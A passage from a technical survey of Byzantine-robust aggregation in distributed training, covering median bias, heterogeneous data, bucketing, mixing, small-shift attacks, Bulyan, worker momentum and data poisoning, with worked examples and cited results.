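If b = 1, the program needs a separate gradient for every example, which ordinary training never produces. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual procedure for one layer of a language model, in which the program stacks the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs for the whole batch, then computes the batch gradient directly with a single matrix multiplication.

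Keeping the examples separate requires storing a full copy of the layer's gradient for each one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one gradient takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per number. A batch of 4,096 examples would need 275 gigabytes for this layer alone, while 64 group averages need 4.3 gigabytes. The computation is also less efficient, as *ZEMA* (2026) explains, because the multiplication must be done separately for each example instead of over the whole batch at once.

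Storing separate gradients quickly uses up memory, even when training adjusts only a small part of a model. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) reports a test on a language model with three billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Storing separate gradients was infeasible for more than two layers, but compressing them with a random transformation made three to five layers possible.

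Some calculations do not need the separate gradients at all. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, gives an efficient way to find the length of every example's gradient. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for example i is the outer product of the layer's input x_i and the gradient δ_i at its output, so its length is ‖x_i‖ × ‖δ_i‖. In the same way, the inner product of two examples' gradients is

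$$(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$$

Weiszfeld's iteration needs only the inner products between gradients. A program could therefore find the weights for the geometric median without storing each example's gradient, then compute the median with a second backward pass that weights each example's loss. This takes more computation for text, because each inner product involves every pair of tokens (words or word fragments) from the two examples. The coordinate-wise median has no equivalent shortcut, since it must compare the gradients' individual entries.

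*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) avoids storing the groups' gradients by taking the median of losses instead. It trains two versions of a network and calculates the average difference between their losses for each group. Each update uses only the gradient of the group with the median difference, so the program needs just one number from each of the other groups. However, a group with a typical loss difference may still have an unusual gradient.

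On a dataset of 2,597 tumour samples, their method identified the cancer type with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for ordinary training of the same network. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, reached 84.4%, so the ordinarily trained network was probably a weak baseline, and the 13-point gain may overstate the benefit of the median.

### Whether large batches already make the noise normal

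Karimireddy and colleagues accept that large-scale training for standard image recognition averages enough examples to make gradients nearly normal and the median's bias negligible. They do not accept this for language.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, provide recent evidence that language is different. Their model of gradient noise allows infinite variance and lets the noise grow with the gradient, and they report that it matches measurements from training GPT-2 models. They trace the heavy tails to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare. If the variance were truly infinite, averages would not become normal at any batch size. A finite dataset always has finite variance, so in practice the question is whether b is large enough for averages to be close to normal.

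Batches are often too small for a median over groups of tokens to preserve the gradient signal from rare tokens. If a token occurs once per million and its occurrences are independent, each group must contain about 693,000 tokens for half of the groups to include it. A batch of four million tokens has room for only five such groups, and a median over five groups withstands two corrupted ones. Rare words tend to cluster in particular documents, so the groups would need to be even larger.

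Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, cast some doubt on how much these tails matter for training. They compared gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter and usually does much better on language models. With small batches and careful tuning, gradient descent with momentum performed about as well as Adam. If heavy-tailed noise were the main reason for Adam's advantage, the gap should be widest with small batches, where the noise is greatest. The result does not show that the noise is normally distributed, and a median could still be biased even if ordinary training works well despite the noise.

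The batch size needed may also change during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measures gradient noise in OLMo2 language models of several sizes and finds that its variance grows as the parameters move away from their starting values. The measurements use random changes to the parameters, so this pattern may not hold along the path that training takes. If it does, σ rises during training, and b must rise in proportion to σ to keep the median's bias from growing, unless the skewness falls.

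## Workers with different data

Larger batches bring the median closer to the mean only if every worker draws its examples from the same distribution. In federated learning, workers such as phones or hospitals often have heterogeneous data, meaning the distribution differs from worker to worker. Increasing the batch size b then brings each worker's gradient closer to that worker's own mean, and the median of those means can be far from their average however large b becomes.

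Suppose three honest workers have exact gradients of −1, −1 and +5 for one parameter. The mean is +1 and the median is −1. A training step subtracts the gradient, so ordinary training with the mean lowers the parameter, while training with the median raises it.

Suppose each worker's loss is ½(w − a)², with a equal to 1, 1 and −5. At w = 0, this gives the three gradients above. Ordinary training moves to w = −1 and reduces the average loss from 4.5 to 4. Median training moves to w = 1 and increases the average loss to 6. It stops there because two of the three gradients are zero, which makes the median zero. The first two workers' losses fall to zero, while the third worker's loss rises.

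*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows the same limit on what larger batches can do, in an MNIST experiment with imbalanced classes and no Byzantine workers. Each worker averaged the gradients of 32 images. With shuffled data, the coordinate-wise median reached 97.7% accuracy, so batches of 32 were large enough to prevent the failure seen with single images. When the images were sorted by class before being divided among the workers, about half of the workers held only the largest class. The median's accuracy fell to 80.4%, and its model learned only two or three of the ten classes, while the mean still reached 98.8%.

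### Adding noise before the median

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, analyse training with the coordinate-wise median when workers' data differ. Their bound on the size of the true gradient includes a term for the distance between the expected median and the mean, which does not shrink with more training steps. An example shows that this error comes from the median itself and not from a weakness in the proof. If three workers' losses are lowest at 0, 1 and 5, training settles at 1, where the median gradient is zero but the true gradient has size 1. Majority voting on signs fails in the same way, because the vote follows the sign of the median.

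One remedy is to add random noise to every worker's gradient before taking the median. The noise distribution must be symmetric with a single peak, like the normal distribution. If the noise is much larger than the differences between workers, each worker is about equally likely to supply the middle value. With m workers, a small change in any one worker's gradient then changes the expected median by about 1/m of that amount, as it would change the mean.

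The table shows the effect of normally distributed noise on the gradients −1, −1 and +5, whose mean is 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Expected median | Standard deviation of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.44 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between the expected median and the mean shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω, where ω is the standard deviation of the noise. With normally distributed noise, the gap shrinks as 1/ω², because reversing the sign of every gradient must also reverse the sign of the expected median, which rules out a 1/ω term. In the table, doubling ω from 6 to 12 cuts the gap from 0.17 to 0.04.

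But this also makes the update much noisier, so training takes longer. At ω = 12, the median's standard deviation is eight times the gradient it estimates. In the theorem, ω grows in proportion to (Td)^(1/4), where T is the number of steps, so that the true gradient vanishes in the limit. The bound on the squared gradient then falls as d^(3/4)/T^(1/4), compared with √d/√T for ordinary training, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps instead of four.

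Noise also weakens the protection against Byzantine workers. Suppose two honest workers both send −1 and a Byzantine worker sends an enormous positive value. Without noise, the median is −1. With noise at ω = 12, the median is the larger of the two honest workers' noisy values, which averages 5.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trade-off of this kind.

Mini-batch sampling already supplies some of this noise. With heterogeneous data, a larger local batch can make the bias worse because it removes noise that moves the expected median towards the mean. In tests on MNIST, where each machine held only one or two digits, sign voting with exact gradients stalled while the true gradient was still large. Adding noise or using mini-batches let training continue. The noise was too small to close the gap between the expected median and the mean by itself, and Chen and colleagues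 suggest that it may also have helped training explore more parameter values.

### Averaging random buckets of workers

Bucketing mixes the workers' vectors with one another instead of adding noise to them. At each step, the server:

1. puts the m vectors in random order;
2. cuts the list into buckets of s vectors;
3. averages the vectors in each bucket;
4. takes the median of the m/s averages.

This resembles the fixed groups of workers in the previous section, but reshuffling at every step keeps the same workers from always being outvoted.

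Suppose four honest workers send −1 and two send +5, so the mean is again 1 and the plain median is −1. With random buckets of two, the two workers sending +5 share a bucket in one shuffle out of five, which gives bucket averages of −1, −1 and 5 and a median of −1. In the other four, the bucket averages are −1, 2 and 2, and the median is 2. Over many steps the result averages 1.4, which is much closer to the mean than the plain median is.

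Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between clean inputs by s. In return, as with fixed groups, the corrupted share can rise by a factor of up to s. If ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest workers' vectors, and s is large enough to bring the corrupted share close to one half but not too close, the geometric median's expected squared error is at most of order

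$$\frac{f}{m}\,\rho^2$$

This falls to zero as the Byzantine share does, which neither median achieves alone. The extra factor of d in the paper's bound for the coordinate-wise median is avoidable, as is the √d in Bolatov and colleagues' bound.

Buckets of two made a large difference on the sorted MNIST data with no attackers:

| Aggregation rule | Shuffled data | Sorted data | Sorted data with bucketing |
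|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Centred clipping did not need bucketing here, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, although the user has to choose the clipping length.

They also tested an attack that exploits the differences between workers. Five of 25 workers copied one honest worker, so its unusual data counted six times. No filter can identify the copies as false, because each is identical to an honest gradient. On balanced but sorted data, bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 64.3% to 78.6% and the geometric median's from 78.9% to 91.2%. The ordinary mean reached 92.7%.

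The loss of robustness can be severe. Buckets of two can lower the breakdown point from one half to one quarter, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. The accuracy guarantee also holds only on average over the shuffles, and in the six-worker example, one shuffle in five gave no improvement.

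### Averaging each vector with its nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random buckets with a fixed procedure, nearest-neighbour mixing:

1. For each of the m vectors, find the m − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of those m − f vectors.
3. Take the median, or apply another robust rule, to the m averages.

If a Byzantine worker sending 100 joins the three honest workers that sent −1, −1 and +5, mixing replaces each value with the average of its three nearest values, including itself. For each honest worker, these are the three honest values, which average 1. The Byzantine worker's average is 34.7. The median of the four averages is 1, which equals the honest mean, while the median without mixing is 2.

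A less extreme attack gives a different result. If the Byzantine worker sends −3, it is closer to the two workers at −1 than the honest worker at +5 is, so their averages include −3 instead of +5 and become −1.67. The Byzantine worker's average is also −1.67, while the average for the worker at +5 stays at 1. The median is therefore −1.67, which is further from the honest mean than the −1 obtained without mixing.

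Let R be a rule's worst-case squared error relative to the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean. With mixing, this ratio is at most

$$\frac{8f}{m-f}\,(R+1)$$

For both medians, the paper's bound on R is 4(m − f)²/(m − 2f)². With one Byzantine worker in 100, mixing reduces the bound from 4.1 to 0.41. With four in 17, it raises the bound from 8.3 to 23. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves the bound when f/m < R/(8 + 9R). For the medians, this means that less than about 9% of the workers are Byzantine. Because this condition compares two upper bounds, mixing can still help when the condition isn't met.

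It did help in the paper's experiments on MNIST, which used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, with very uneven mixtures of digits across workers. The workers sent momentum instead of single gradients. Each training run was scored by its highest accuracy, and the table gives the lowest score under five attacks. Without attackers, aggregating with the mean reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
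|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The comparison put bucketing at a disadvantage because buckets of two turn 17 workers into nine inputs, and the Byzantine workers can corrupt four of them, almost half. Mixing lowered the geometric median's score from 92.0% to 81.3% under one attack, but the geometric median did much worse without mixing under two others.

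The trimmed mean's large gain from mixing is surprising, because its worst-case ratio was already of the best possible order without mixing. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests that an average-case analysis might explain the gain. Mixing needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so its computation grows as m²d, compared with md for the coordinate-wise median.

### The error that no rule can remove

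The attack with −3 succeeds because the server cannot determine which of the outlying workers is honest. This ambiguity limits any single aggregation step, as the section on the geometric median showed, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it also limits every training method.

Suppose nine of ten workers have losses minimized at w = 0, and the tenth sends gradients from a loss minimized at w = 10. The right answer is w = 1 if all ten are honest, but w = 0 if the tenth is Byzantine and has invented its loss. The gradients are the same in both cases at every step, so any algorithm is off by at least 1/2 in one case.

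Let ζ² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. The general result is that any algorithm can end at a point where the squared length of the true gradient is at least

$$\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{4}$$

Taking more steps, using larger batches or computing exact gradients does not change this limit. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing match it up to a constant factor, so no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

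Gaucher and colleagues state a sharper version, which also allows for disagreement that grows with the gradient. They let the average squared distance be as large as ζ² + B²‖g‖², where g is the honest workers' mean gradient. The lower bound then becomes

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}$$

No method can give a useful guarantee once the Byzantine share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the usual 50% when B = 0, but only 10% when B² = 8. Training on strongly heterogeneous data, where B is large, may therefore fail well before half the workers are corrupted.

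Recent methods remove other sources of error but not the error caused by differences between workers' data. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) combines two layers of momentum with a technique that gradually cancels sampling noise. The method's remaining error is still proportional to ζ² times the aggregation rule's worst-case ratio.

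There is an exception when ζ = 0, which requires a single set of parameters at which every honest worker's gradient is zero. A network with enough parameters to fit everyone's data may come close to this. Honest workers then agree more and more as training proceeds, and a persistent attacker stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in this case training can reach a point where the true gradient is zero, provided B² is less than 1/(60cf/m), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With 10% Byzantine workers and c = 1, B² must be below 0.17. They also found that B² falls as networks get larger, which makes the exception more plausible for large models. However, fitting every worker's training data does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

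### Whose data the median discounts

The most direct recent evidence on real workers comes from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), which reports 54,214 training runs on three medical datasets, each divided among the four to six hospitals, centres or regions that supplied the data. The models were simple: logistic regression, a survival model, and a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network.

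The two medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all gave the least influence to the institution with the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 6% of the patients. For breast cancer and skin lesions, larger institutions tended to have less influence, with correlations between size and influence from −0.35 to −0.77. The workers that a median discounts are therefore a minority by number, but they may hold more data than the rest.

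Weighting each hospital by its number of patients can also remove the median's protection. One centre held 53.4% of the skin-lesion images. Because that centre has more than half of the total weight, the weighted median is its vector whatever the others send, so if it is Byzantine, it controls the result.

Malkani also trained without the attacking centre, to separate the harm done by its false updates from the loss of its honest data. When the largest centre attacked, the weighted rules lost 16 to 25 percentage points to the false updates. The unweighted rules lost only 2 to 4 points to them, but a further 8 to 10 from losing the centre's data. Bucketing helps little at this scale, because six hospitals make only three buckets of two, and four hospitals make too few buckets to withstand even one attacker.

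Evidence about rare categories is less clear. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of network attacks with the coordinate-wise median and differential privacy. As they increased the privacy noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected category fell from 75% to 21% of the rate for the best. With the most noise, the model detected 52.5% of one rare category and 20% of another (one example out of five). All ten workers had the same mixture of data, and the main experiments did not include the mean, so the results do not show how much of the loss came from the median. Tory and colleagues consider the privacy noise the main cause.

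Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, object that when honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median can be a compromise that matches no participant's direction. This is not necessarily a fault, because the mean is often such a compromise too, and minimising the average loss requires one. Choosing a single participant's vector avoids the compromise but can work badly. In their CIFAR-10 tests with very uneven data, Krum, which picks one vector close to its neighbours, averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks.

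Some training methods enlarge participants' updates in proportion to a power of their loss, to give more influence to those whom the model serves badly. This makes these participants look even more like attackers to a server that checks the size of updates. *FUSE* (2026) addresses the conflict by giving the server a small trusted set of labelled examples, which the lower bound assumes it does not have. The method rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest high-loss updates that the enlargement is meant to protect. Under the worst attack on each benchmark, its accuracy was 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

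## Attacks that stay within the normal variation of honest gradients

A breakdown point of one half means that a Byzantine minority cannot move the median arbitrarily far, but it does not guarantee that the median is close to the true gradient. Classical robust statistics focused mainly on whether an estimate stayed finite and less on its accuracy, as Karimireddy and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Accuracy matters in training because small errors in the same direction add up over many steps. Workers' gradients vary at random even when all workers draw on the same kind of data, and an attacker can hide such errors within that variation.

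### Moving the median to another honest value

With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the median of a coordinate is the 13th smallest of the 25 values. If the Byzantine workers all send a high value, the median becomes the 13th smallest of the 20 honest values, whereas the honest median lies between the 10th and the 11th. In general, with m workers of which f are Byzantine, this attack moves the median from the middle of the honest distribution to the point with about m/(2(m − f)) of the honest values below it, which is 62.5% here. For normally distributed values, the 13th of 20 is on average 0.31 standard deviations above the mean.

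Byzantine workers can shift the median as far as possible without sending extreme values. If all five send v, the median is v when v lies between the 8th and 13th honest values, and otherwise it is whichever of those two is nearer to v. Sending a million therefore has no more effect than sending a number just above the 13th honest value. Seven honest workers exceed that number, so a server that looks for outliers will not flag it.

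| Byzantine workers out of 25 | Honest value that becomes the median | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13th of 24 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 13th of 20 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 13th of 17 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 13th of 14 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 13th of 13 | 1.67 |

The standard deviation here is that of one honest worker's average, σ/√b, so larger batches reduce the shift.

A shift of 0.31 standard deviations is slightly larger than the median's random error, which is about 0.25 with 25 honest workers. But over 100 steps, the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 2.5 standard deviations, while a constant shift adds up to 31.

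In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that small, consistent shifts across many parameters can ruin training. Their attacker does not need to see the honest workers' vectors, because it can estimate the normal variation from the data of the workers it controls. To test how large a shift training can tolerate, they first shifted every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation and aggregated them with the plain mean. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10.

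Baruch and colleagues then corrupted 20% of 51 workers on CIFAR-10, shifting their gradients by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell to about 43% with the mean, 33% with a trimmed mean that averages the values nearest the median, and 20% with Krum. The mean did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum returns a single vector and could select the attacker's. They did not test either median. Their result does not justify returning to the mean, because an attacker could use one worker to defeat the mean and the rest to make the small shifts.

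Even smaller shifts, of 0.2 standard deviations, were enough to train a hidden response to images with a pattern in the corner. On MNIST, models trained with any of the robust rules gave the attacker's response on at least 99.9% of marked images and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images. Models trained with the mean gave it on 37% of marked images, and on 100% in a test with larger shifts.

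### When the median points against the gradient

A small enough step lowers the loss only if it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that a robust rule should be judged by this standard, because bounding the aggregate's distance from the honest mean does not ensure that the step meets it. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1 but the median is −0.1, so the update moves the parameter the wrong way.

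Their theorem covers the largest possible minority, m = 2f + 1. Let s be the standard deviation of one entry across honest workers, equal to σ/√b. The theorem states that Byzantine workers can make the expected median point against the true gradient g if every entry of g satisfies

$$|g_j| \;<\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{m-f-1}}$$

With 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, the right-hand side is 0.29s. The attack is much easier under normal noise, where the table above gives a shift of 1.67s. Even five Byzantine workers out of 25 can reverse the sign of the expected median in any coordinate where the gradient is smaller than 0.31s.

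However, the theorem can fail when the noise is very skewed. If the honest values are usually zero and occasionally large and positive, the condition can hold, yet the median cannot be negative because it lies between two honest values. The proof relies on the spread among the values in a single round, which may be much smaller than s when most of the variance comes from rare events.

The danger grows towards the end of training. The true gradient approaches zero near a minimum, but the noise from sampling examples usually does not, so the condition eventually holds. For a one-parameter loss of ½λw², five Byzantine workers out of 25 can hold w about 0.31s/λ from the optimum, where their push cancels the gradient. Making the batches four times as large halves this distance. If a network fits every training example, however, the noise also vanishes.

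### One large change among many small ones

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes another way to hide an attack, which allows larger changes as the number of parameters grows. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, and over d coordinates these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can submit a gradient that is about as far from the honest ones but puts the whole difference in one coordinate.

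If the noise has standard deviation s in every coordinate, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2ds². Now take a Byzantine vector that equals the honest mean except in one entry, where it differs by γ. Its squared distance from an honest vector is about ds² + γ². It is therefore no further from the honest vectors than they are from one another, as long as

$$\gamma \;\le\; s\sqrt d$$

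With a million parameters, the altered entry can be wrong by 1,000 standard deviations. A rule that returns one of the received vectors, as Krum does, may pass on the whole change.

The geometric median passes on part of it. If all f Byzantine workers alter the same entry, the balance condition from the section on the geometric median gives a shift in that entry of about

$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{m(m-2f)}}\;s\sqrt d$$

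With five Byzantine workers out of 25 and a million parameters, an attacker can shift a single entry of the geometric median by roughly 250 standard deviations. The coordinate-wise median would limit the average shift in that entry to 0.31 standard deviations, but it allows the same shift in every entry at once, for a total length of 0.31s√d, where s is the standard deviation and d is the number of parameters. The two medians therefore allow errors of similar total length, but only the geometric median lets an attacker concentrate the error in one parameter.

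A concentrated error can do lasting damage to a neural network by pushing the parameters into a region where the loss is nearly flat but the network is useless. Training may still converge there, as the theory guarantees. El Mhamdi and colleagues attacked an MNIST network for only the first 50 epochs, with 27 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones. The network had not recovered 950 epochs later under either Krum or the medoid, both of which return one of the received vectors. With nine Byzantine workers out of 39, both rules still failed at a learning rate of 1. They withstood the attack at 0.2, but training was slower. El Mhamdi and colleagues call the medoid "GeoMed" and did not test the true geometric median.

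### Bulyan

The remedy in the same paper, Bulyan, compares whole vectors first and then individual coordinates:

1. Use a rule such as Krum to select one vector, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining vectors until m − 2f have been selected.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the m − 4f values closest to it.

The method requires m ≥ 4f + 3, so more than three quarters of the workers must be honest. With 39 workers and f = 9, it selects 21 vectors and averages three values in each coordinate.

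In each coordinate, the median of the selected values lies between two honest values, and Bulyan averages only the values closest to that median. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, if the total noise of a whole vector stays fixed, every entry of the result is on average within a distance of order 1/√d of any honest worker's entry, which is about one coordinate's standard deviation, s. The coordinate-wise median alone already gives this kind of protection. The selection step adds a guarantee that if the selected vectors point on average within some angle of the true gradient, Bulyan's result does too.

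In tests with nine Byzantine workers out of 39, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients. Without an attack, it slowed training when batches were very small, but the slowdown was slight with batches of 24 images per worker on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

Bulyan does not stop small shifts in every coordinate. In the CIFAR-10 test by Baruch and colleagues, it reached about 29% accuracy, less than the trimmed mean. Its first step can help the attacker by discarding honest vectors. If it selects 27 vectors from 51 and keeps all 12 corrupted ones, the corrupted share rises from 24% to 44%.

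### The limit on rules without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no improvement in the aggregation rule alone can solve this problem. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names separately in each round. That includes both medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. On some strongly convex problem, the final loss of any such method exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

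$$\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\lambda}$$

where λ is the curvature of the loss. More training steps do not reduce this error.

The proof compares two training problems with one parameter. In the first, all workers are honest, and each usually sends λw but with a small probability p sends λw − s/√p. These rare values move the optimum from zero to s√p/λ. In the second, honest workers always send λw, so the optimum is zero, but the Byzantine workers imitate the rare values. If p is f/(6m), the number of rare values almost never exceeds f, so the Byzantine workers can reproduce the first problem exactly. A server that ignores which worker sent each value receives the same collection of numbers in both problems, so its answer must be wrong in at least one.

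The theorem requires f to be at least 4(1 + log T) for T rounds, which is about 32 Byzantine workers for 1,000 rounds. It therefore does not strictly apply to experiments with 25 workers, though the attacks above also work at that scale.

The two problems differ in who sends the rare values. In the first, different workers send them in different rounds, while in the second, the same f workers always do. A server that tracks what each worker sends can use this difference. If the attacker can take over different workers in each round, the server loses this advantage and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that participants register in advance, so that none can pose as another.

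### Worker momentum

The simplest way to use this history is worker momentum, the running average that each worker sends in place of its latest gradient:

$$v_{i,t}=\beta\,v_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}$$

The server then applies the median or another robust rule to these averages. The order matters because ordinary momentum, which the server computes after aggregation, does not track which worker sent each gradient, so the theorem still applies to it.

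An honest worker's noise is independent from one step to the next, so it partly cancels in the running average. If the parameters change slowly, the noise variance falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value. A persistent shift does not cancel, so a Byzantine worker that adds one standard deviation to each of its gradients shifts its average by the same amount. At β = 0.9, this shift is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the honest averages, which puts the worker outside their normal variation.

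Byzantine workers don't have to follow the formula, but they can move the median only within the range of the honest vectors, which is now much narrower. The table shows the effect of five Byzantine workers out of 25, measured in standard deviations of a single honest gradient.

| β | Standard deviation of honest vectors | Average shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
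| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Momentum also reduces what the median discards from honest gradients. At β = 0.9, it lowers the noise as much as a batch 19 times as large would and cuts the bias from skewness by a factor of about 14, without using more examples per step. However, the average includes gradients computed at earlier parameter values, so it lags behind the true gradient, and the learning rate has to be small enough to limit that lag.

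For a suitable learning rate and β, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,T}\cdot\frac{1+f}{m}}$$

where σ² is now the expected squared length of the noise in one example's gradient. This goes to zero as T grows, which the theorem above rules out for methods without memory. With f = 0, it is the best possible rate for ordinary training. With five Byzantine workers among 25, reaching the same value takes about six times as many steps, ignoring constants.

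This proof needs an aggregation rule whose squared error shrinks in proportion to f/m, which neither median provides on its own. The paper's own rule, centred clipping, has a guarantee only when at most about 10% of the workers are Byzantine. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, removed both restrictions. They proved convergence for either median with any Byzantine minority, provided that all honest workers draw from the same distribution. For five Byzantine workers out of 25, they show that the geometric median's distance from the honest mean is at most about twice the largest distance between any two honest vectors. This guarantee would be weak for single gradients, but honest workers' running averages move closer together during training, so the permitted error shrinks.

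Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. Without momentum, the small-shift attack significantly lowered accuracy for every robust rule. Momentum generally helped all of the rules against four kinds of attack, and training was more stable with a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99 than with 0.9. Centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

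The paper is inconsistent about how many Byzantine workers these attacks used. Its main text gives 11 for the reversed-gradient attack and five for the others, but an appendix gives 11 for all of them, and the size of the small shift matches 11. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested momentum and robust aggregation separately and together on three image datasets, and found that either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

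### Improvements from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues pass each worker's running average through a second running average. They prove that this roughly halves the variance when β is close to 1. A single average with a memory twice as long would achieve the same reduction with the same average delay, so lower noise alone does not justify the second layer. The second layer may be more useful for their other aim of limiting the errors that arise when workers compress their vectors before sending them.

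Their faster version also corrects the old average for the latest change in the parameters, by computing each new batch's gradient at both the current and previous parameters. Halving the length of the final gradient then takes 8 times as many steps, instead of 16 times as many. Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved this rate for the case without compression in 2021.

Momentum can slow early training because the running average takes time to catch up. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports MNIST tests in which reaching 79% accuracy without an attack took 80 megabytes of communication with plain gradients and 94 with ordinary worker momentum. When the Byzantine workers reversed the honest mean, reaching 78% took 75 megabytes with plain gradients and 104 with momentum. These targets are low for MNIST, so the results are weak evidence about the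 end of training, where momentum should help most.

The median can also fail when only some workers take part in each round. If the server picks five workers at random from 25, of which five are Byzantine, the Byzantine workers form a majority in about one round in 27, and no median can protect that round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that a method can tolerate both Byzantine workers and partial participation by clipping the differences between successive gradients, which limits the harm from a round with a Byzantine majority.

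None of these methods averages away lasting differences between workers' data. Malinovsky and colleagues prove a convergence bound for Muon in which worker momentum shrinks the error Byzantine workers can cause by exploiting noise, but not the error they can cause by exploiting differences in data. Their CIFAR-10 tests, which used β = 0.9 and a geometric median with bucketing, fit this pattern. When eight of the 25 workers were Byzantine and sent a small reversed gradient, Muon reached 69.1% accuracy if the workers had very different mixtures of classes and 90.1% if the mixtures were much more alike.

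In these tests, the small-shift attack also worked against normalised gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that gives every update the same length. With five Byzantine workers and very uneven data, the attack lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 34.4%. Muon did better overall, but its average accuracy did not reflect the full damage. Under an attack that adapted to the training run, Muon's average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, while its accuracy on the worst-recognised class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

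## Poisoned training data

A worker with poisoned data can send only gradients that some example would produce. Every guarantee against f Byzantine workers also holds against f workers with poisoned data, because a Byzantine worker could have sent the same vectors. But a rule designed to withstand arbitrary vectors may be less accurate because it also guards against attacks that poisoned data cannot produce.

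### How much weaker a poisoner is

In the worst case, a poisoner can keep the training loss about as high as a Byzantine worker can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove this for an attacker who controls the whole datasets of f workers. Let λ be the least curvature of a bowl-shaped loss, and let ζ² again limit the average squared distance between the honest workers' true gradients and their mean. On some problems, every gradient-based method ends with a loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

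$$\frac{f}{m}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\lambda}$$

The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of this order even against Byzantine workers. Guarding against fabricated gradients therefore increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

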